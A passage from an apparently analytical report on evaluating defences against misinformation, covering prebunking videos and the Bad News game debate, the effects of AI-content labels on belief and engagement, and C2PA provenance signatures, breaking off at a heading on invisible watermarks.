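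All six headlines contained a technique, so "none of these" was never the right answer. Someone who had just heard the term "false dichotomy" might choose it for any odd sentence and score well. Including neutral headlines would have shown whether viewers had learned to recognise the technique or only its name. The questions also did not test whether viewers could tell what was true. A headline about a sick pensioner who got "TERRIBLE medical care" after an "ENORMOUS wait" uses emotional language, but the story could be accurate.

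### What a campaign can honestly announce

A sponsor could accurately describe the same campaign in several ways. Most announcements would lead with its reach of 5.4 million people. Nearly a million watched the videos. If the videos caused the whole measured difference, at most about 43,500 more people could answer one question correctly the next day. At $0.05 a view, the campaign cost about $48,000, or at least $1.10 for each extra correct answer.

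Surveys of what people remember are not much better. Suppose 20% of people surveyed before a campaign say they have heard of false dichotomies, and 35% of those surveyed afterwards do. The rise might be due to a television programme on the subject that month, or people who remember the adverts may be likelier to answer the second survey. Knowing the term also doesn't mean someone can spot a false dichotomy in an argument they agree with. Confidence is an even weaker sign. The laboratory videos raised it by up to half a standard deviation, but people who feel confident can still be wrong.

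A valid evaluation of a prebunking advert would withhold it from a random group of eligible users and later ask both groups the same questions, half of them about neutral headlines. The simplest fair analysis compares everyone in the two groups, whether or not they watched. But if 18% watch and the video helps them by 4.5 points, the difference between the groups is only 0.8 points. Detecting that takes about 62,500 answers per group, so with a 4% response rate the platform would have to survey about 1.6 million people in each.

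A cheaper design shows the control group an unrelated advert of the same length and compares only the people who watched 30 seconds of either. The comparison is fair if both adverts keep the same kinds of people watching. The evaluator can check this by comparing how many people skipped each advert and whether those who stayed were similar in age and viewing history. For campaigns too small for either design, an online experiment is better than a before-after survey, as long as the sponsor doesn't present the experiment's result as the effect of the adverts.

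### The dispute over inoculation games

More than a million people have played the *Bad News* game. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported a randomised experiment in which playing it lowered the perceived reliability of false headlines by 0.60 standard deviations. But players may have come to trust all headlines less, including true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. For each point on the rating scale, they plotted the share of true items rated at least that reliable against the share of false items. Better discernment moves the curve further from the diagonal, while greater suspicion only moves people along it. When the true and false items were comparable, players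 had moved along the curve, becoming more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling which ones were false.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the changes in test results from before to after the game in these and later experiments. The table gives some of these changes in standard deviations and marks statistically significant ones with an asterisk.

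| Group | Change in discernment | Change in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Online players in the first study (about 14,000) | +0.17* | +0.40* |
| Players in the 2020 experiment (198 people in two groups) | +0.09 | +0.47* |
| Players in a 2021 experiment (118 people in two groups) | +0.12 | +1.40* |
| Control group in the same 2021 experiment | −0.20 | +0.55* |
| Players in India (1,002) | +0.45* | +0.15* |
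| Players who also did exercises with feedback (2,558 people in two groups) | +0.06* | +0.16* |
| Players without the exercises, same experiment | −0.05 | +0.35* |

The before-after column can overstate the game's effect. In the 2021 study, the control group, who had not played the game, also became more suspicious between the two tests, by 0.55 standard deviations. Without that group, the researchers would have credited the game with the players' whole increase of 1.40.

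The gain in the first study may not be real. The true headlines had received so much press coverage that people rated them near the top of the scale from the start, which left little room to measure any change. The study therefore could not show how the game affected discernment.

In the Indian study, which looks like the strongest evidence for the game, people rated one set of headlines before playing and a different set afterwards. If the second set was easier, discernment would seem to improve even if the game taught nothing. Seabrooke and colleagues ran the test again with 150 Indian adults and gave about half of them the two sets in reverse order. The chance of rating a true headline above a false one was 73% before the game and 72% after. However, people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so the order of the sets can't fully explain the original improvement.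 The new study had no control group and only two true headlines per test, and it was too small to detect a gain much below 0.3 standard deviations.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found the same pattern among 353 Canadian undergraduates, who became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. They also point out that the choice of items can make suspicion look like a benefit. If people start out believing the false items and doubting the true ones, becoming more suspicious mostly lowers their belief in the false ones.

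Researchers who develop inoculation methods replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It also separated discernment from response bias, and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall.

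In his newsletter article *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says the reply moved him back towards thinking inoculation works. He is still concerned that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling the results makes the estimate more precise without removing the flaw.

Differences in the test items could explain much of the disagreement. In the video experiments, the technique is the main thing that separates a manipulative post from its neutral version, so someone who learns to spot it will do well. Technique doesn't separate true news headlines from false ones as clearly. Seabrooke and colleagues cite work that found highly polarised coverage in reputable newspapers, and polarisation is one of the techniques the game teaches players to distrust. So both sides could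 be right about their own tests. The news headlines are closer to what the public needs to judge, provided researchers draw them from real feeds and use more than two true ones.

Other pooled estimates don't settle the question. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but it measures how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. Both measures would improve if people became more suspicious of all content. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* concluded that inoculation improves discernment. But according to Seabrooke and colleagues, most of its estimates for the studies both teams analysed also show lower trust in real news.

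Warning people about false statements doesn't have to make them doubt true ones too, but this effect is hard to rule out with a small trial. In exploratory analyses for *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation that stressed accuracy made people better at judging false statements meant to delay climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations. Any change in their accuracy on true statements was smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations, which leaves room for a loss that outweighs the gain.

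### Recent trials, and falsehoods written by AI

Researchers wrote most of the headlines in the YouTube and *Bad News* experiments or adapted them from real posts. Guo and colleagues tested prebunking on false claims that a language model wrote about recent events. On 7 and 8 July 2026, they randomly assigned American adults to no briefing, a reminder to think about accuracy, a lesson on persuasion strategies, the same lesson with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false, or only the reminder about persuasive wording.

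The full briefing's average gain in discernment was 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. But with about 150 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects about twice that size. A new trial would need about 700 people per group to reliably detect a gain of 0.15.

The full briefing had a more promising result on claims that participants said they knew little about, where it widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80). On familiar claims, it widened the gap by 0.04 points. The researchers had planned this analysis in advance, and the difference makes sense because people who lack the facts have to rely more on how a claim is presented.

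But participants reported their familiarity with the claims after the briefing. If the briefing made some of them less sure of what they already knew, it would have changed which claims counted as unfamiliar, and the two groups would not have rated comparable sets of claims. Asking about familiarity before the briefing would avoid this problem. Briefed participants named a strategy from the briefing in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for participants who had no briefing, so most of them were not consciously using the lesson.

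Guo and colleagues ran the same test on a language model that answered as 50 simulated Americans. The full briefing widened the model's gap by 1.29 points, more than five times the 0.23 points for real people. An evaluator who used simulated people to save money would have reported a large effect. The briefing can also help people who write disinformation, because the simulated judges found claims more believable when they were written with knowledge of the strategies.

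The playbook trial tested only written claims. A lesson on emotional wording may be little help against a cloned voice that calmly announces a change of polling place. Prebunking against voice cloning needs to be tested with both cloned voices and genuine recordings of the same people. The genuine recordings are needed to check whether prebunking also makes people doubt real speech. The general reminder that Clark and Lewandowsky tested weakened belief in what a real video showed as well as in a deepfake.

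Some experiments have tested prebunking in more realistic settings. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people in the UK real misinformation posts on a simulated social media site and measured how much they engaged with them. Inoculation and tags marking posts as false both reduced engagement, but inoculation reduced it more. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested whether people who learn about emotional manipulation notice it unprompted while they scroll, and found only a limited benefit.

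One reason could be that people are told what to look for in a quiz but not in a feed. Another trial, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that inoculation against emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when people were also prompted to think about accuracy. A prebunking trial should therefore include the feed test even when the quiz results are good.

Results on one subject may also not carry over to another. Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found benefits for one health topic in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*. Baird and colleagues found that most of the evidence concerns health, and the evidence on elections is much thinner. An election agency that relies on vaccine trials is assuming that people will use the lesson as readily against claims about a rival party, even though they may want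 those claims to be true.

### From a quiz answer to less sharing

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, used a simulation to estimate what the YouTube result would mean for sharing on Twitter. Their model of Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022 estimates whose posts each user sees and how likely the user is to retweet them. To represent prebunking, they lowered the chance that users would retweet accounts on a list of untrustworthy sources.

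They list four assumptions behind this step:

- An effect measured on YouTube carries over to Twitter.
- The lesson lasts a whole month.
- A better quiz score reduces sharing in proportion.
- People see as many posts as before.

They also started from the larger of the two YouTube results, an effect size of h = 0.13 for false dichotomies. When every user got the prebunk, the average user retweeted 1.6 fewer posts a month, and the division of the network into separate audiences barely changed.

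A drop of 1.6 retweets per user implies a very strong video. In the same simulation, accuracy prompts that cut the chance of retweeting untrustworthy sources by about 10% removed only 0.3 retweets per user. If the effects scale in proportion, prebunking cut this kind of sharing by roughly half. The estimate may be this large because of the unit of measurement. Lowering a share by an h of 0.13 takes it from 50% to 43.5%, or from 5% to about 2.6%. Most people retweet only a small fraction of what they see, so a small difference on a quiz can become a large relative fall in sharing.

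The assumption about duration matters just as much. If the effect halves every two days, an h of 0.13 measured after 18.4 hours averages only about 0.016 over a month, an eighth of the figure in the simulation. The laboratory experiments suggest a further reduction, because the gain in sharing choices was about a third of the gain in recognition. But the simulation leaves out the possible benefit that users who retweet fewer falsehoods expose fewer of their followers to them.

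The Twitter campaigns provide a rough check against real behaviour. If the prebunking video had halved viewers' sharing of unreliable links, and 7.5% of the group had seen it, the group's sharing rate would have been about 0.018 percentage points lower than the control group's. It was about 0.004 points higher, which doesn't support the idea that one video halves sharing. The evidence is weak, though, because that campaign used the video on emotional language, which did worse on YouTube, and some of the links may date from before the adverts ran.

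Roozenbeek and colleagues explain that so little might change because six conditions must hold before a video stops someone sharing a falsehood, and each condition leaves fewer people. This table illustrates the drop-off with invented shares for a campaign aimed at a million users.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| They share false posts | 5% | 50,000 |
| They do so by mistake, without a strong motive | 30% | 15,000 |
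| They are open to this kind of lesson | 50% | 7,500 |
| They actually watch the video | 25% | 1,875 |
| They meet a false post while they remember it | 20% | 375 |
| They would have shared the post, and the video stops them | 10% | about 38 |

Different guesses could easily make the total ten times larger or smaller, but an effect on even 380 people in a million would be almost impossible to detect in a field trial. Improving the video changes only some of the rows. Showing it while a particular fake is spreading would raise the number in the fifth row, and might do more good than better animation.

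Supporters of prebunking can fairly argue that sharing is the wrong test, because most people who see a falsehood never share it, and a video that helps them disbelieve it has worked. But anyone who makes this argument has to show that the video improves viewers' discernment, and can't also claim that the campaign slowed the spread of falsehoods.

### How long it lasts, and for which outcome

Older inoculation research, which mainly prepared people for specific persuasive attacks, found that resistance lasted about two weeks before fading. The effects of the technique videos seem to fade faster, since the video about emotional language lost its effect within 48 hours.

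Some researchers therefore suggest a booster, a short reminder some time after the first lesson. In a trial, an effect of timing can easily look like an effect of the booster. For example, the video whose 6-point effect halves every two days adds about 0.5 points on polling day if shown a week before the election, but about 4.2 if shown the day before. A group that saw it on both dates would do far better than a group that saw it only the week before, even if the earlier showing contributed almost nothing. The trial therefore needs a third group that sees the video only on the day before. It should also test each person only once, because rating headlines is itself practice and may act as a booster.

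The best-supported finding is that people recognise a manipulation technique better immediately after watching a short video about it. A small gain probably remains a day later, and the main reason for doubt is the YouTube study's matched control group. Videos probably also help people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the *Bad News* game improves people's judgement of true and false news, and the playbook trial was too small to show whether its briefing does. Trials that measured stated willingness to share had conflicting results. The Twitter campaigns showed no change in actual sharing, but a small change could have gone undetected.

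None of these trials measured votes, money lost or damage to a reputation. An agency that wants to protect voters from a fake released the night before an election could reasonably pay for a cheap video shown that week, if it has first checked that the video doesn't make people doubt genuine news. The agency has no good reason to expect a video shown in the spring to still work in November.

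## Evaluating labels on AI-generated content

A label appears with the content, so it relies less on memory than a prebunking video, which helps only people who still remember it when they see a fake. But labels can make people doubt accurate posts that are labelled or trust false posts that are unlabelled. An evaluation that looks only at labelled fakes misses both effects.

### Labels about origin and labels about harm

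Researchers call a notice like "AI-generated" a process label and one like "Misleading" a harm label, and each needs its own test. Suppose a newspaper illustrates a report about a real flood with an AI-made picture. A process label succeeds if readers understand that the picture is not a photograph and still believe the flood happened. If the flood never happened, a harm label succeeds when readers stop believing that it did. Evaluators should therefore ask viewers both whether AI made the picture and whether the event took place.

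*It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) reports that labels on political images made people think humans had been less involved in creating them. The labels had no effect on whether people thought the images were true or said they would engage with them. A platform could call this a success if it wanted to tell users about origin, but not if it wanted to stop them believing falsehoods. The labels had the same effect on images that AI had not made, so people also believed labels that were wrong.

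*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) compared the two kinds of label in an April 2025 study of 877 German Instagram users. Each participant saw 12 mock posts. Six were genuine news photographs, and six were images generated or altered with AI, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the boxing ring. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really taken place.

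On a scale from 0 to 100, the "AI-generated" label lowered the rating by 9.1 points and the "Misleading" label by 9.3, each a little under 0.3 standard deviations. These similar effects don't show that wording doesn't matter, because the small print under both labels said that the post contained media generated with AI, and the "Misleading" version only added that it might mislead. The AI images also showed events that had not happened as depicted, so anyone who reasoned "AI made it, so it isn't true" was right every time, but the same reasoning would fail for the picture of the real flood.

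An earlier American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues did find a difference. According to figures that Pawelczyk and colleagues quote, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27, though the confidence intervals overlap. Some posts also fit only one of the labels. One image in the German study showed Greta Thunberg's sign with an offensive slogan in place of the original "Free Palestine". If someone changed it with ordinary editing software, "Misleading" would be accurate but "AI-generated" would not.

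### What a label does to belief

The study with the most representative sample is *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), which surveyed 3,861 adults in Britain in mid-2024. They came from a panel that recruits people through randomly chosen addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page that looked like BBC News. For a random half, the article ended with a round "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

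| What participants rated | Scale | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.163 (significant) |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.096 (significant) |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.022 (not significant) |
| Concern about misinformation in online news | 5 points | −0.014 (not significant) |

Perceived accuracy fell by about 4% of the scale's range. The study found no effect on support, and its sample was large enough to rule out all but a small loss. The reported p-value of 0.616 implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to +0.06.

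Whether the fall in perceived accuracy is good or bad depends on the article. Both groups read the same text, and the label gave no information about whether it was accurate. If it was, the label made readers slightly worse informed.

People who knew more about AI may have reacted less. Before the article, half the participants read a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news media use it. The researchers expected the explanation to strengthen the label's effect, but it weakened the effect by 0.160 points. This implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The researchers suggest that the explanation made AI seem more normal. If so, a label may have less effect now than in 2024, when 53% of those asked had heard at most a small amount about generative AI or weren't sure. However, the "AI-generated" label had a larger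 effect in Germany in 2025 than in the American experiment of December 2023, so there is no clear downward trend across the studies.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, had already found a similar drop in two online experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines and people's willingness to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done all the work without a human, not that the headline was false. A label that describes how much AI contributed might therefore do less damage to accurate content, but an evaluator would have to test that exact wording.

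### True posts with a label and false posts without one

Labels can make people believe labeled true posts less and unlabeled false posts more. In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found the second effect with fact-check warnings and called it the implied truth effect. People who saw warnings on some false headlines rated headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate. For AI labels, researchers call it the implied authenticity effect.

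The German experiment could test whether labelling some posts changes how people rate unlabelled ones, because one group saw no labels. People who saw labels on other posts rated unlabelled posts 1.9 points higher than that group did (95% interval 0.6 to 3.1). The difference was 2.4 points for genuine photographs. It was 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, which was not statistically significant.

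The table combines these results with the direct effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues labeled only AI images, so they did not measure a label's effect on true posts. The table assumes the same fall for true posts as for fakes, since Altay and Gilardi found that labels lowered belief in true and false headlines alike.

| | The post has a label | The post has no label, but others in the feed do |
|---|---|---|
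| The event did not happen | −9 points (benefit) | +1 point (harm) |
| The event happened | about −9 points, assumed (harm) | +2 points (benefit) |

A study that tests only labelled fakes measures the top left cell. It would report a 9-point success even if the label made people doubt any post it was attached to. The same response bias affects prebunking trials, but here the doubt is about the labelled posts in particular.

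The other cells can matter more because they contain more posts. Take a feed of 1,000 posts, 20 of them false. Suppose the platform labels 7 of the false posts and 50 of the true ones, such as news reports with AI illustrations. If each point means that one viewer in a hundred changes their mind, the expected changes for a viewer who sees the whole feed are:

- false posts with a label: 7 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6 fewer believed
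- false posts without a label: 13 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1 more believed
- true posts with a label: 50 × 0.09 = 4.5 fewer believed
- true posts without a label: 930 × 0.02 ≈ 19 more believed

The study of labelled fakes would report only the 0.6. Adding the next two lines makes the labels look harmful, and adding the last makes them look very good. But the last line relies on a small estimate from an experiment that labelled a quarter of the posts, compared with 6% in this feed. If labels at that lower rate raised trust in unlabelled posts by only 0.2 points, the gain would be about 2 posts, less than the 4.5 lost. An evaluator can't tell whether this labelling scheme helps until somebody measures spillover with a realistic share of posts labelled.

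Some of the extra trust in unlabelled posts is justified. In the German experiment, half of the 12 posts were genuine, but once three of the fakes were labelled, six of the nine unlabelled posts were genuine. Someone who relied on the labels would have been right to trust the unlabelled posts a little more. The extra trust harms people who see a fake that wasn't labelled. As labelling improves, there are fewer unlabelled fakes, but people have better reason to believe each one.

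Coverage, the share of fakes that get a label, therefore affects how much a label does overall. With the German estimates, the change in belief across all fakes is

coverage × (−9.1) + (1 − coverage) × 1.1

If every fake had a label, belief would fall by 9.1 points. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) found platform labels on 33% of deepfakes in posts on risky subjects. At that level of coverage, belief would fall by about 2.3 points. Below 11%, labels would make people believe fakes slightly more on average. The formula assumes that the 1.1-point rise in belief in unlabeled fakes is the same at every level of coverage, which is unlikely, and the true rise might be zero. Still, anyone who quotes the 9-point effect should also say what share of fakes would be labeled.

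Measuring all four cells requires a group that never sees a label, as well as people who see a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang showed 433 people true and false science posts, with or without an AI label. Each person saw both labelled and unlabelled posts, which makes the comparison more precise because people act as their own controls. But if seeing a label changes how someone judges the next unlabelled post, their judgements of unlabelled posts no longer show what people would think without labels.

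The same problem slightly inflates the direct effect in the German study. The study compared labelled fakes with unlabelled ones, but half of the ratings of unlabelled fakes came from people in the label groups. If spillover had raised those ratings by 1.1 points, the true effect of a label would be about half a point smaller than the published 9 points.

Spillover is also hard to measure because it is small. To distinguish a rise of 1.1 points from zero, Pawelczyk and colleagues would have needed several times as many participants and more than six fakes. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments on both side effects with 11,044 respondents, closer to the size needed. Sanderson and colleagues found only limited evidence that labels made unlabelled images seem more human-made. The average age in the German sample was 31 and only four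 participants were 65 or over, so it can't show how labels affect the older users whom platforms may worry about most.

One possible remedy is to label genuine content too. When Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" label to some headlines, the implied truth effect disappeared. A "Human-made" label might do the same for AI images, but nobody has tested it in the German design, and it would help only if deceivers couldn't easily attach it to fakes.

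### Persuasion that survives a label

People can notice a label, believe it and still be persuaded. In the British experiment, the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy without lowering support for universal basic income. But everyone read the article, so the experiment can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce. A proper test needs a group that reads nothing, or a measure of people's opinions beforehand.

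Isabel Gallegos and colleagues studied persuasion more directly by showing people messages about geoengineering, importing drugs, salaries for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms, with different labels for who had written them. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* explains that an AI label could have made the messages more or less persuasive, because people may see AI as a source of expertise or distrust it. The labels made little difference to how persuasive the messages were, and this held across political parties, education levels, ages and previous experience with AI. That makes it less likely that distrust in one group was cancelling out trust in another. An earlier version of the study, *AI-Generated Content and Public Persuasion*, also reported a limited effect, but it isn't separate confirmation.

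Whether this result is a failure depends on the label's purpose. The label worked if it was meant to tell readers who wrote the message. Readers who judge an argument for letting colleges pay athletes by its reasons need not change their minds on learning that AI wrote it. But the label did not protect readers from persuasion, so a government should not rely on it to defend against mass-produced political messages.

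A recording is different because it persuades as evidence that something happened. Clark and Lewandowsky found that a fake confession still influences viewers a lot when they know it is fake, though it should then carry no weight. They asked participants to explain their answers, so it is possible to count how many thought the person guilty because of the video. One experiment used the official who seemed to admit taking a bribe. Another, with 223 people in the UK, used a fictional vegan influencer who seemed to admit she had been seen eating a burger.

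| Video | Thought the person guilty because of the video, with no warning | The same, after a warning that this video was a deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 87% | 47% |
| Bribe, real recording | 90% | 66% |
| Burger, deepfake | 88% | 56% |
| Burger, real recording | 83% | 79% |

Whether a warning worked depends on the comparison. In the bribery experiment, the warning cut the share of people convinced by the deepfake by 39 percentage points. But that share was still 37 points higher than among people who saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession, only 10% of whom thought the official guilty because of the video. The warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect. The comparison with the drowned-out confession also matters for policy, because it approximates what would happen if a platform took the fake down. Clark and Lewandowsky argue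 that regulators should consider removing or banning such videos as well as labelling them.

The flagged deepfake also affected judgments other than guilt. In an earlier experiment with 175 people, those who had seen it rated the official 1.3 points lower on the seven-point scale for suitability for a public position than those who had heard only the slot machine.

The rows for real recordings show the effect of a platform mistakenly putting a deepfake warning on a genuine video. In the bribery experiment, the warning stopped about a quarter of viewers from relying on true evidence. In the burger experiment, the drop was 4 points, and the fall in average guilt ratings was not significant. Each group had 34 to 60 people, so the two results may not really differ. Either way, an evaluation should include wrong labels, because any automatic detector will mislabel some videos.

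These experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary label would help viewers recognize a good deepfake. The warning filled a page that participants read before the video, whereas a label in a feed can be a small icon that people scroll past. Participants also relied on clues in the videos. Of the 30 people who correctly called the burger video a deepfake after the warning, 20% mentioned the warning as a reason, and 80% pointed to something in the video, such as visual defects. The researchers made that deepfake in 2024, and viewers of a flawless one would have only the warning to go on.

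*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) describes an experiment in which a witness in a deepfake accused another person, who did not appear, of a crime. Giving viewers reasons to distrust the witness did not make the warning more effective, so adding reasons for doubt to a warning may not help.

### Engagement, and who chooses to disclose

Platforms can measure likes, comments and shares far more easily than beliefs, so many claims about labels will rest on engagement. A fall in engagement is hard to interpret without knowing what the posts contain, because it is useful if the post is a deepfake of a minister but harmful if it is a charity's honest AI animation.

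Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labels reduce engagement. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 325 and 371 people, who looked at Instagram profiles with content labelled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Both AI labels reduced engagement, especially with emotional content. According to Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, the content was identical under each label, and engagement fell much less when the label was "AI-enhanced".

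But those experiments compared the "AI-generated" label with a "human-created" label, which almost no real post has. If the "human-created" label makes people like a post more, the gap between the two labels is larger than the effect of adding an AI label to an ordinary post. Sanderson and colleagues tested political images and found no effect on stated engagement. The results could also differ because of the subject, since people may care more about who made an emotional post than about who made a political picture.

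Engagement can be the wrong goal when choosing the timing of labels. Seeger and colleagues found that revealing AI's involvement late improved people's emotional response to AI-enhanced content. A company that judged labels by engagement would therefore put them at the end, where they do least to prevent deception.

Small design experiments can also mislead. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI images with labels at three levels of detail. More detail made the labels seem more transparent but didn't change engagement, so a survey of how transparent a label seems can't show that it changes behaviour. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments with 760 people that ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no label did. A vague label might therefore look like the strongest measure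 against disinformation while also driving people away from accurate posts.

The largest study of real behaviour comes from TikTok. In a working paper, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared posts from before and after TikTok began requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement* puts the dataset at 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts with a disclosure got about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*

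A gap like this can appear even if viewers ignore the label completely, because creators decide whether to disclose. Suppose labels have no effect on anyone, and two creators each post the same number of handmade and AI videos. Ana's handmade videos average 1,000 likes. Her AI videos, which she discloses, average 900 because they are less interesting. Ben is more popular. His handmade videos average 1,500 likes, and his AI videos, which he never discloses, average 1,350.

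| Comparison | Likes | Apparent effect of the label |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled posts against all unlabelled posts | 900 against 1,283 | −30% |
| Ana's labelled posts against her own unlabelled posts | 900 against 1,000 | −10% |
| Ana's AI posts after she started disclosing against her AI posts before | 900 against 900 | 0 |

Comparing posts from the same account removes the difference between Ana and Ben, but not the difference between AI and handmade videos. Only comparing AI videos with AI videos gives the right answer here, but researchers must find a way to identify the AI videos Ana posted before she had to disclose them. After the rule, she may disclose only her dullest AI videos, which would make the label look harmful. TikTok may also have changed its recommendations in the same months. Accounts that never use AI can serve as a comparison group for such changes, as long as the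 changes affect AI and handmade videos equally.

The published version of the study also includes eight preregistered experiments, which don't depend on creators' choices. Carney and colleagues found that disclosure itself reduces engagement, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole TikTok gap, though the experiments can't show how much of the 7% to 8% the label caused. They trace the loss to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because viewers think the creator made less effort. The loss was smaller when disclosures signalled more effort.

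That explanation limits what the TikTok figures can show about disinformation. People follow influencers partly because they feel they know them. They may feel no such bond with an anonymous account that posts a fake explosion, so a label may reduce that account's likes by less. The study also provides little evidence about posts meant to deceive, because their creators have a strong reason not to disclose AI use. Most voluntarily labelled posts are probably harmless, so it is probably honest creators who lose most of the likes, which gives them a reason to hide their use of AI next time.

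A platform can separate the label's effect from the creator's choice by randomising who sees the label. For each post with an AI disclosure, it shows the label to a random half of viewers and hides it from the other half. The post, creator and timing are the same for both halves, so the platform can compare likes per viewer. If 5% of viewers normally like a post, detecting a 7% fall, to 4.65%, takes about 62,000 viewers in each half. A single popular post could supply them, but the platform should include many posts, since the effect may differ between a dance clip and a news image. It would also have to monitor the comments, because viewers who see the label may write "this is AI" where the others can read it.

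Where the law requires a visible notice, a platform can randomise users between two permitted wordings or sizes to test which works better. The test wouldn't show how either compares with no notice, because the platform can't legally withhold the notice from a control group.

Randomising viewers can't show how labels change what creators do, but the platform could randomly choose accounts to receive a prominent reminder to disclose AI use. It could then compare how often accounts that did and didn't get the reminder use AI, how often they disclose it and how many likes they get. The reminder might double disclosure but also lead some creators to remove the traces that detectors use to recognise AI content. The platform would need an independent check of their posts to notice this, because its own records would show only the increase in disclosure.

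## Evaluating provenance signals

To label AI images automatically, a platform first has to recognise them, and many platforms look for a provenance signal that the image generator left in the file. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao et al., 2026) reviewed the rules of 40 platforms and found that nine, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, said they look for such signals. Cameras can also add signals to genuine pictures. An evaluator needs to know what a signal can prove and how often one reaches a viewer who understands it.

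### Signed metadata

Viewers see records that follow the C2PA standard under the name Content Credentials. The process has five steps.

1. A camera, image generator or editing program writes statements about the file, such as the date or the fact that AI made it.
2. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and adds it to the statements.
3. It signs the bundle, called a manifest, with a secret key. A certificate links the key to a company or device.
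4. When someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own manifest to the earlier ones.
5. Checking software, called a validator, recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

If the check succeeds, the holder of the key signed these statements and nobody has changed the protected parts of the file since. The check cannot reveal events that nobody recorded, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out, or show that a scene is what it seems. For example, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, used a real photograph of a meteor that only seemed to fall into a volcano. A camera could have signed that photograph correctly.

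The check can also give the wrong answer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI image that someone signed with a Nikon camera. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved validator still showed the signature as valid. Another showed it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The standard allows this because it lets cameras leave some data, such as location, outside the protected part of the file so that people can remove it later for privacy.

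Authentic files can fail as well. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. That is a problem for election records, which US officials must keep for 22 months. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, written for Microsoft, which helped found C2PA, they argue that a record signed in a secure environment and backed by a watermark can give high-confidence results. But they agree that ordinary offline cameras need secure hardware before anyone can trust their records. An evaluator should measure how many forged files a validator accepts and how many honest files, including old ones, it rejects.

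### Invisible watermarks

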